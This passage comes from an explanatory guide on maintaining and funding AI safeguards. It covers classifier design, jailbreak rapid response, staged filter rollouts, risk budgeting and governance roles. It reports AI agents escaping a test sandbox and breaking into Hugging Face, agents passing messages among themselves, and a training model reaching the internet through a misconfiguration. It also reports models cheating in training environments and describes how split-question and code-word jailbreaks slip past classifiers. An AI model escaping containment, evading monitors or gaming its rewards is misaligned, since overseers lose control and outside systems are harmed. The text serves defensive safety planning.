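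- Add a layer. The old protection stays, and the new layer only has to catch what it misses. The monitor misses 8% of attack sessions, so to get down to 2% the company needs a layer that catches three-quarters of those. A layer that catches three-quarters of all attack sessions won't do if they are mostly ones the monitor already stops.
- Restrict who can use the ability, or how far. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, list identity checks for users of models with very high misuse potential, and limits on tools and on long unsupervised tasks. Restrictions shut out some honest users, and an attacker can borrow or steal an account.
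- Withdraw the feature. This costs everybody the whole benefit, and it only removes the risk that came through that feature.

Restriction and withdrawal are the only safeguards that work without distinguishing attacks from ordinary use, so they are the natural stopgaps when adequate protection doesn't exist or won't be ready in time. For biology, the company can limit detailed answers to users whose identity it has checked that same day, then build a filter that reads whole conversations. For cybersecurity, it can stop the code tool from contacting any server that the user hasn't proved they own. If the assistant gains access to the customer database by mistake, someone can disconnect the assistant from it within the hour.

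Managers will feel pressure to lift stopgaps early, because honest users complain about them every day while the risk goes unseen. The company should therefore write down in advance what evidence would justify lifting each one. For biology, that could be a test showing that skilled attackers need more than three hours per request. By the earlier estimate, this would keep the extra risk just under the limit of 0.05 attacks a year.

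### What evidence to ask for

Expert opinion on safeguards is easier to find than measurements of how well they work. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts in 2024 whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of systemic risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Incident reporting and sharing security information got the most agreement, 70% to 91% depending on the risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, and 51% to 84% for filtering inputs and outputs. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible.

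These results record what the respondents thought at the time and are weak evidence of how well any measure works. If 84% of experts agree that filters help, the filters may stop most attacks or very few. Respondents also had to assume that the law required the measures, that companies carried them out well and that competent regulators oversaw them, which rules out most of the ways safeguards fail in practice. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry. "Filtering" was a single item, so a list of forbidden words and a specially trained model would have received the same score.

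For a particular safeguard, the company should ask for the following:

- Independent tests by skilled attackers who know how the safeguard works, can change their approach after each failure and earn money if they succeed.
- A trial on the company's own traffic, because public test sets contain few of the odd things that its users ask.
- The rate of false refusals, both overall and among people who work in the sensitive field.
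- The delay before users see the first words of an answer. A filter that waits for the complete answer has more to go on, but users have to stare at an empty screen.
- The computing cost per message on ordinary traffic.
- The effect on other layers. The company bans accounts after repeated flags from its biology filter, so a new filter that flags less often would also weaken the bans.

A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice also needs to check whether the measure is state of the art in the Code's stricter sense.

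### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published measurements of a safeguard and its successor that cover most of this list. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original, which uses two classifiers, or models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. One checks the user's input and the other checks the assistant's output.

The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model with no training in refusing requests writes questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and rewords them and disguises them with known jailbreaks, and the classifiers train on the results and a large stock of harmless text. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list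 and repeat the process. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. Users can therefore read an answer while the model is still writing it.

The paper's best-known results come from different versions of the system. For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any public service.

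A later version covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but all those attempts were automated. The result of 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak came from a different version, so no single tested system achieved both that result and the small increase in refusals.

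#### How the successor works

Further testing revealed a flaw in the design. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Such tricks can also make the model less useful. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32%, but another lowered it only to 49%. This difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a trick that weakens the model even less.

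Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic closed the gap and then brought the cost down:

1. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request. This costs about 50% more than the old pair of classifiers.
2. In a two-stage version, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms because it never refuses anything itself.
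3. In the final version, a linear probe takes over the screening. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already calculates as it writes, so it costs almost nothing to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system combines their two scores to decide whether to refuse.

The table compares the four designs. A weakness is serious if an attack can get the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

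| Design | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction compares the final version with the exchange classifier, but the reduction from the old system is about 29-fold. If the old system added roughly 24% to the computing needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%.

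The reduction in false refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper. For a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that would be a drop from 38,000 blocked requests to 5,000. But the 0.38% came from a version with different rules and thresholds, and it counted conversations, not single requests. When they measured the old type of system again, it refused only 0.073%, or 7,300 requests a day, which is a fairer figure to compare with 5,000. The two-stage version would block only 3,600, so the final design blocks about 1,400 more harmless requests a day than that version but costs an eighth as much.

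The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, so a biology teacher could be worse off after the change.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin, because the final version's score depends on a single discovery. Even if it were exactly as weak as the old system, testers would have found at most one serious weakness about 12% of the time in that many attempts. Across the three newer designs, testers found 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which makes a real improvement more likely. However, Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty terms between some of the tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the two-stage version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

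The example company could justify switching on cost alone, as long as the new safeguard was no less robust. But if it licenses its model from a supplier, it probably can't use the probe, which needs access to the model's internal calculations. It would have to ask the supplier to provide a probe or settle for something like the two-stage version.

### Quick fixes from a few examples

A new safeguard takes months to design, but an attack can spread in days. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a developer can get from seeing an attack once. They took one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at other harmful requests. They then used the imitations in five defences and averaged the results over three guarded models.

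Retraining the input filter worked best. It cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and of altered versions by a factor of more than 15, while hardly increasing refusals of harmless requests. Automatically written rules that match suspicious text patterns also worked well on unaltered attacks, but did much worse on altered ones.

Suppose an attack works 60% of the time. After retraining, the original attack would work at most 0.25% of the time and an altered version at most 4%. At 4%, someone who makes 25 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A quick fix therefore protects well against people who copy a jailbreak from a forum, but poorly against its inventor, who can alter it and keep trying.

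Real attacks may also succeed more often than the altered versions in the study. Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves, such as switching from a cipher to Morse code, whereas an attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works. The models in the study are from 2024 or earlier. The method also assumes that the developer finds out about successful attacks, which is far from certain if the harmful answers look harmless.

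This method is a bad fit for the example company's biology problem. Each part of a split question looks harmless, so a filter trained to block the parts would block a lot of ordinary biology. The company would need to train a filter on whole conversations, which its current filter can't process.

### Changing over without opening a gap

The safest way to start is to run the new safeguard on real traffic without acting on its results. Anthropic ran the final version of its classifiers this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the 0.05% refusal rate comes from that month.

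If the old and new filters run on the same messages, staff can concentrate on the ones where the results differ. Suppose the old filter would block 1,500 of the example company's two million daily messages and the new one 1,000, with 700 blocked by both. That leaves 800 messages that only the old filter blocks and 300 that only the new one blocks. Reviewers check a sample of the 800 for dangerous requests that the new filter would let through, and a sample of the 300 for new false refusals.

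Ordinary traffic contains too few attacks to show whether old weaknesses are still fixed. The company therefore has to replay every past attack that worked, along with variations. Even if the new filter stops all 300 of 300 attacks, its true failure rate on attacks of that kind could be as high as about 1%.

The replay should go through the complete system, because a good classifier doesn't help if the surrounding software doesn't act on its flags. During the test of the first Constitutional Classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

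Next, the company can switch on the new filter for a small share of users and then expand it to more. At 1% of traffic, the filter would handle 20,000 messages a day and should block about ten. If it blocks thirty on the first day, the company can stop the rollout before it affects most users.

During a staged rollout, an attacker with several accounts can look for one that still has the weaker filter. The company can avoid this by leaving the old filter on for everyone and blocking whatever either filter flags until the rollout is complete. In this example, running both filters for everyone would block 1,800 messages a day instead of 1,000, which is tolerable for a week or two.

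The company also needs a plan in case the new filter fails. Normally that means keeping the old filter ready to take over. But if attackers already know how to beat the old filter, the company should instead return to its stopgap of limiting biology questions to vetted users.

### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had to replace several layers at once in 2026. In July, AI agents that it was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), safeguards had failed or were missing in several places:

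- The company hadn't switched on the protections that it uses for customers, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the production software and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.
- Its monitors read models' written reasoning in many other settings, but they weren't running on these tests.
- The isolated environment depended on a shared service for installing software, and that service had flaws nobody knew about.

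The incident also shows how a patch can fail. By 4 July, the agents' activity had crashed the shared service. The security team closed a known route, removed exposed passwords and other credentials, and rebuilt the service. On 8 July, agents found another way to the internet through the rebuilt service, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Another team had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the crash didn't know how significant this was, so they focused on repairing the service when they should have been containing the agents.

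After discovering the activity on 19 July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models, as a stopgap, in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could restart. As it announced in August, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

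OpenAI added the replacement layers over the following months. It redesigned its network so that a single breach shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. By November, its training environments for frontier models had no live internet connection, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's new safety policy.

OpenAI's new monitoring resembles Anthropic's final design. Detectors that need little computing read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated reviewers that need more. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. That is far more than Anthropic's classifiers seem to need, but OpenAI's reviewers examine long sequences of actions. For the most serious alerts, staff have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.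 OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if the switch breaks down.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will also give four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. A formal safety case for each training run is further off. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

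BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the records of the July incident. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is a useful check that an old weakness is closed, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from that same incident.

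The second piece of evidence is better because it comes from an unplanned incident. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to get past the new isolation and reach the internet. The new monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI still stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

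Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its repairs work. California has sued the company, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The outside evaluators' reports should make it easier to judge how much has improved.

### Replacing too often or too late

Replacing a safeguard and waiting to replace it both have drawbacks, which the company can compare at least roughly. Some engineers will object that every replacement is a chance to break something, and the software error in Anthropic's test and OpenAI's rebuilt service support their objection. Staff also know how an old safeguard behaves, whereas a new one may have faults that take months to appear.

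For biology, the split-question attack raised the estimated extra risk from 0.019 to 0.099 successful attacks a year. If a new filter would bring it back to 0.019, waiting another three months for a more thorough check adds (0.099 − 0.019) × 0.25 = 0.020 expected attacks. With no safeguards, the extra risk is 0.124 a year. If skipping the check brings a 10% chance of a fault that disables the filter for a week, it adds 0.10 × (0.124 − 0.019) ÷ 52, or about 0.0002 expected attacks. Waiting therefore adds about 100 times as much risk as skipping the check. The individual numbers are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result.

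A temporary restriction can make a longer trial acceptable. If limiting biology questions to vetted users lowers the extra risk to 0.025, the expected loss over the same three months is only 0.0015. This is a good reason to restrict access first and then take care in replacing the safeguard, even though the restriction annoys people.

The objection is strongest when the old filter still meets its limit and the new one is only slightly better. Suppose an upgrade would lower the extra risk from 0.019 to 0.017, and another upgrade that includes the same improvement is due in three months. Skipping the first one adds 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005 to the risk. If there is again a 10% chance of a fault that disables the filter, but staff take a month to notice, installing it adds about 0.0009, so the company should skip that upgrade and wait for the next. If staff could notice such a fault within a day,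 the added risk from installing would fall to about 0.00003, and even the small upgrade would be worth installing.

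## Dividing staff, money and computing by severity

By now the example company has more safety work than its staff can do. It needs a biology filter that reads whole conversations and a stronger monitor for cyberattacks, and it still has to run the data-leak tests and read the week's news. The company therefore needs a way to divide its staff, money and computing among its three risks.

### What official texts ask for

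Providers that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice agree that their management bodies will oversee how they allocate resources to the people responsible for systemic risks. These resources must be appropriate for the risks, and Measure 8.2 lists four kinds: people, money, computing, and access to information and knowledge. Access to information is easy to forget in a budget, but well-funded biology testers will learn little without past test results or a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

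Under the Code, test teams also need enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The more a provider relies on one safeguard when it calls a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test that safeguard. For the example company's cyber risk, that safeguard is the monitor. Under Commitment 9, the resources signatories put into tracking and reporting a serious incident depend on how severe it was and how far their model was involved.

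The Code's recital on proportionality mainly concerns how closely a provider scrutinizes risks, rather than how it budgets for them. It lets a provider examine and document a smaller risk in less detail.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is revising. The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) recommends setting priorities by the assessed level of risk and the system's potential impact, and warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources. It also recommends that organisations safely stop deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) adds that organisations should start by measuring the most significant risks and record any that they don't measure.

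The playbook that accompanies the framework comes closer to a method. NIST's *Govern* describes multiplying impact by likelihood to get a risk score, then rating the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. NIST's *Manage* advises giving more resources to systems for which the organisation tolerates less risk. The organisation still has to decide how much staff and money each score warrants. The framework also lets it set priorities by impact, likelihood, "or available resources or methods", which can rank the same risks in three different orders.

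Barrett and colleagues' Berkeley profile, which adapts NIST's framework to general-purpose models, lists high-priority steps that all its users should take at a minimum, including red-teaming and setting limits on acceptable risk. A company short of staff can use the list to decide which steps to keep, but the list doesn't show how to divide staff between them. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, see this as a general weakness of frameworks organised by type of activity. Such frameworks support broad decisions about resources but can make it hard to rank the activities.

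None of these rules specifies how many people or what share of a budget to assign to each level of risk, so the company has to choose its own method and be able to defend it.

### Three ways to rank the same risks

The table gives invented figures for one year, with losses in arbitrary units. Expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss if it happens. A unit of effort might be one engineer for a year with the computing they need. The last column gives the marginal risk reduction, the expected loss that the next unit of effort would remove.

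| | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Share that the next unit removes | Marginal risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Cyber misuse | 5% | 400 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Data leaks | 90% | 10 | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |

A company that ranks risks by severity puts biology first, then cyber, then leaks. Ranking by expected loss puts cyber first, then biology, then leaks. Ranking by marginal risk reduction puts leaks first, then biology, then cyber. Cyber comes last in this ranking because another engineer would barely reduce its expected loss.

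If the company trusts its figures, it should rank the risks by marginal risk reduction, since the goal is to remove as much expected harm as possible. But the order depends on a guess about the probability for biology. Biology overtakes leaks on marginal reduction when its probability passes 0.15%, and overtakes cyber on expected loss at 0.2%. At 1%, the expected loss from biology rises to 100 and the next unit removes 30, so biology comes first by every measure.

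Nobody can tell a yearly probability of 0.1% from one of 0.15% for an event that has never happened. The earlier estimate of the extra biology risk, based on testers' hours, was 0.019 attacks a year, or a yearly probability of about 1.9%, which is 19 times the figure in the table. Both sets of inputs are invented, but two careful teams could easily disagree by that much.

### What a wrong guess costs

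The ranking only covers the next unit of effort. Suppose the company has ten units, and each one removes the same share of the remaining loss from the risk it is spent on. The first unit spent on leaks removes 4.5, the second 2.25 and the third 1.1, so at some point it is better to switch to another risk. The next table shows how four methods would divide the ten units if the company believes the biology probability is 0.1%. It also shows how much expected loss each division would remove if the true probability is 0.1% or 1%.

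| Method | Units for biology, cyber, leaks | Loss removed if biology is 0.1% | Loss removed if biology is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the most severe risk | 10, 0, 0 | 9.7 | 97.2 |
| Each unit to the largest remaining expected loss | 1, 8, 1 | 18.9 | 45.9 |
| Each unit where it removes most | 3, 5, 2 | 21.5 | 80.6 |
| Five units guaranteed to biology, the rest where they remove most | 5, 3, 2 | 20.5 | 95.4 |

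Dividing resources by severity alone does badly if the guess is right, because the last five units spent on biology remove only 1.4 in total, while the final row spends them on cyber and leaks and removes 12.2. Ranking by expected loss puts eight units into a risk that responds slowly and one into biology, so it does badly if the guess is wrong.

The guaranteed minimum works like insurance. Compared with putting each unit where it removes the most, the minimum loses 1.0 if the probability is 0.1% and gains 14.7 if the probability is 1%. On these figures, it is better on average if there is more than about a 6% chance that the higher probability is correct.

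Ordinary expected loss can account for this uncertainty if the company uses a better probability. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1%, it should calculate with 0.19%, which would move effort towards biology even without the minimum. The minimum is still useful because people tend to write down their most likely value and leave out the small chance of something much worse. It also prevents a manager from cutting the biology team whenever a quarter passes without an incident.

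### When severity should set a minimum

If the company spends too little on preventing leaks, it will have several within a year and can move staff to address them. If it spends too little on biological risks, the first sign could be an attack, and later spending can't reverse the harm. The Code lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse among the features that help to identify a systemic risk.

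Marginal calculations also tend to undervalue backup layers. Ee and colleagues describe an accident in January 1961, when a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, so only the last one prevented an explosion. An engineer who had assumed beforehand that each mechanism failed once in a hundred times, independently of the others, would have expected the first three to fail together once in a million times and seen no point in paying for a fourth. But the same accident disabled all three. The biology minimum should therefore fund layers that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a filter and identity checks, before a second filter trained on the same examples.

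Anyone who can imagine a catastrophe could claim a minimum allocation. The Code's recital on the precautionary principle accepts that some risks lack the data for a complete assessment, but it asks providers to consider current trends in research and use, so imagining a risk is not enough. To guard against weak claims, the company could require a written account of how the harm would happen and at least one test result that supports a step in that account. Biology meets this requirement because the company's own testers got useful answers in an afternoon.

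A minimum is also wasteful if there is nothing useful to spend it on. If each additional unit removed only 1% of the biology risk, five units would remove about 5%, and the company would be spending them mostly for appearance. It would do better to spend one or two units looking for a safeguard that works and to withdraw or restrict detailed biology answers in the meantime, which takes little staff time. NIST's advice to stop deployment also applies in this case.

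The other two risks each need a small minimum allocation. If the company believed that the biology probability was 1%, putting each unit where it removes the most expected harm would give eight units to biology, two to leaks and none to cyber. This calculation treats cyber's 5% as fixed, but if nobody updated the monitor, attackers would learn to beat it and the probability would rise. The company should therefore set aside enough staff to keep each existing safeguard at its present strength before dividing the rest.

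### Risk matrices and their critics

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability on one side and bands of severity on the other. The Code accepts one as a way to express an estimate of systemic risk, with either words or ranges of numbers in the bands. NIST's red, amber and green scale serves a similar purpose. The company's matrix might look like this:

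| | Loss under 100 | Loss of 100 to 1,000 | Loss over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability over 10% | Amber (data leaks) | Red | Red |
| Probability of 1% to 10% | Green | Amber (cyber misuse) | Red |
| Probability under 1% | Green | Green | Amber (biological misuse) |

All three risks are amber, so the matrix doesn't help the company choose between them.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that this problem is built into the method, because very different risks can fall into the same cell. In this example, the biology rating would stay amber even if the probability rose from 0.1% to 0.9% and the expected loss from 10 to 90. Cox also showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, an 11% chance of losing 110 is red, with an expected loss of about 12, while a 9% chance of losing 900 is amber, with an expected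 loss of 81.

According to Cox, risk matrices perform worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The company's three risks fit this pattern. Cox's last point, which matters most for budgets, is that the cells contain no information about what a countermeasure would achieve, so they can't show where to assign the next engineer.

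Defenders of matrices reasonably point out that a matrix is quick to fill in and that people from different departments can argue over it without knowing any statistics. Three amber ratings may even be a fair summary, because the differences between expected losses of 9, 10 and 20 are small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses behind them. Exact figures can also make people think they know more than they do.

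Narrower bands solve part of the problem. The middle cell covers expected losses from 1 to 100, a hundredfold range. Splitting each band in two, so that the top of each new band is about three times the bottom, would reduce that to a tenfold range. When each band is ten times the one below, the company should also add the band numbers instead of multiplying them. If it numbers the bands from 1 to 3 and multiplies, cyber scores 4 and the other two score 3, only because of the numbering. Adding gives all three a score of 4.

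The objection about countermeasures applies however the bands are chosen. The company can use a matrix to decide which risks need a proper estimate, but it has to divide the ten units using figures like those in the earlier tables, however rough. Even rough figures show that the result depends on whether the biology probability is above or below 0.15%, which a reader couldn't learn from the matrix.

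### Watching, testing and fixing

For each risk, the company has to split its effort between watching for changes, testing the system and repairing what fails. The right split depends on which of the three is delaying the others.

Suppose ten people work on updating safeguards, giving 50 working days a week. Monitoring takes four days and turns up five findings that matter. Testing takes 16 days, with two for each finding and six for scheduled tests. Two of the findings need repairs, which take 12 days each, or 24 in total. All this work takes 44 days, leaving six spare.

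Now suppose the company hires two more people to watch for weaknesses and finds twice as many. The engineers now face four repairs a week but can finish only two, so the backlog grows by two every week. The extra findings help somewhat, because the company can apply a stopgap to a weakness it knows about, but it would have done better to spend the money on people who can make repairs.

Anthropic had a problem like this in spring 2026. Its models learn partly in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards, and they could win some of these tasks by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated reviews flagged suspect environments and a person then had to judge each one. The company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and faults arose faster than it could repair them. In April it froze all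 changes to the environments for about a month and had their owners test and fix them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which often happens when people get more alerts than they can examine.

Too little monitoring also creates risks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Better filters would not have helped, because the existing ones weren't switched on for those chats.

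The example company can guard against this by sending a harmless test message through every route to the model each day and checking that it sets off the filter. In the earlier biology estimate, the assistant added 0.019 attacks a year with safeguards and 0.124 without them. If the filter were off for 11 months on a route that carries a tenth of the users, the extra risk would be (0.124 − 0.019) × 0.1 × 11/12 ≈ 0.0096 attacks, which would increase the risk the company accepts in a normal year by about half. A daily check would limit the gap to about a day. Few engineering projects remove that much risk for a few hours' work. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users, so this figure doesn't apply to Anthropic's case.

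A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar makes a related criticism of Anthropic, whose models broke into real systems during tests. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and it confirms that the disclosure prompted the review. It had generally run automated checks on only a sample of the records, after the tests were over.

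As a starting point, the company could give every safeguard it relies on a working daily check, then fund repairs until the backlog stops growing, and only then pay for more work on finding flaws. It should look at the backlog separately for each risk, because a short average delay may hide a biology repair that has waited months behind repairs to twenty small leaks.

### Keeping a reserve

A team with no spare time responds slowly, and the delay gets worse quickly as the team fills up. In the simplest model of a queue, jobs arrive at random, vary in length, and go to a single team in order of arrival. The average wait before a job starts is

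average job length × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of time that the team is busy. If a job takes two days on average, the wait is eight days for a team that is busy 80% of the time, 18 days at 90%, and 38 days at 95%. A manager who raises the team from 80% to 95% busy gets about a fifth more work done and makes everything wait nearly five times as long.

An emergency can take priority over planned work, but then somebody has to stop what they are doing, and a half-finished change to a safeguard can itself be dangerous. Staff kept in reserve for emergencies can meanwhile do useful work that is safe to interrupt, such as writing harder practice break-ins for next year's tests.

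The company can set aside a yearly reserve of money and computing for emergencies. If it has three emergencies a year on average and they occur independently, a reserve big enough for three will fall short in about 35% of years, and one big enough for five in about 8%. The real chances are higher because emergencies in this field tend to come together. For example, one new way of attacking models can defeat the biology filter and the monitor in the same week.

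The company also needs a rule for refilling the reserve and a short list of events that justify using it. Otherwise, it will spend the reserve on ordinary deadlines early in the year. It could base the list on the limits in its register of assumptions. The list would include a working universal jailbreak for biology but not extra testing for a product launch, which the product team could have budgeted for in advance.

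### What companies have done

Anthropic has used staff from other departments as a reserve. In early April 2026, its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its protections, partly because its Mythos model was now valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not describe the move publicly until 31 August.

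The exit criteria are worth copying because they tie the end of the effort to a result rather than a date. The number of engineers is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many it has in total, or how many of the 150 worked on security rather than reliability. It lists results such as blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but doesn't estimate how much they reduced risk.

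Anthropic also admits that the effort did not cover evaluations well, especially those run by outside organisations. The incidents it disclosed in July happened in an outside organisation's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. The company had a serious failure there despite putting an unusually large amount of labour into security. A few people looking for activities that nobody was covering would probably have helped more than another fifty engineers.

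OpenAI made the best-known promise about resources in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then to its Superalignment team. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Fortune (2024), citing six sources familiar with the team's work, reported that it never received the 20%. The team got far less, through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz wrote that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips that models run on. In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into wider research efforts (Goldman, 2024).

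Nobody had defined how to measure the pledge, which would have caused trouble even with goodwill. One of Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The 20% was also a share of a fixed amount, the computing secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the team's share of the company's computing shrank. If the fixed amount was 100 units and the company's computing then doubled every year, five units a year would be 5% of the total in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth.

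Claims about how much computing the team received have the same problem. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short second-hand summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts it at 1% to 2%. That figure can't be compared directly with 20% without knowing whether it is a share of the 2023 amount or of everything OpenAI had later. All these accounts depend on unnamed sources, although several of Fortune's sources agree on the main point.

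More recent figures from the companies are too partial to show what they spend on safety. OpenAI's estimate of 20% for the computing cost of its new monitoring covers only one safeguard, although it sounds like the old pledge. Other costs never appear under "safety". In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after finding signs that the model was learning to cheat. That was a safety expense, but an accountant would probably have recorded it as a training cost. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* warns that many of its goals will need large efforts across many departments, so the safety teams' budget alone would understate the total. Conversely, a company that wants to look responsible can overstate the total by counting ordinary security and reliability work as safety.

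The example company can avoid OpenAI's problem by writing commitments that an outsider could check. "A fifth of our computing for safety" is too vague. A better commitment would be to give the biology testers at least 5% of all the computing the company uses each month, count only the hours they received, and report any shortfall to whoever approved the allocation. This would still measure only the computing supplied, so if the testers receive every hour and getting past the biology filter takes no longer than before, further effort should go to something else.

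## Assigning responsibility, setting deadlines and checking that the process works

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw test agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the crash in early July didn't know how significant that was. One person needed a duty to pass the finding on, and another needed the authority to act on it. More staff probably wouldn't have helped. The example company should assign that duty and that authority before its next emergency.

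### Four roles

The European Commission's Code of Practice divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles and describes who would normally fill them. Small firms can use a simpler version.

| Role | What it involves | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | One member of the supervisory board |
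| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the heads of research and product, and managers under them | The same |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | An executive who doesn't run research or product, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive with this task |
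| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | The board reviews the process itself from time to time |

If the head of product owns the risk, even though they want to launch products, repairs come out of the product budget and the product team can't treat them as another department's problem. The executive in charge of monitoring isn't responsible for a launch, which makes it easier for them to object.

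In the example company, the head of product owns the risks from the assistant. The chief risk officer monitors them, and the heads of biosecurity, security and privacy report to her. Those three also "own" entries in the register of assumptions, but only in the sense that they watch the indicators and raise the alarm. The head of product is responsible for the repair but doesn't watch the indicators, because someone who did both could dismiss a bad result as noise.

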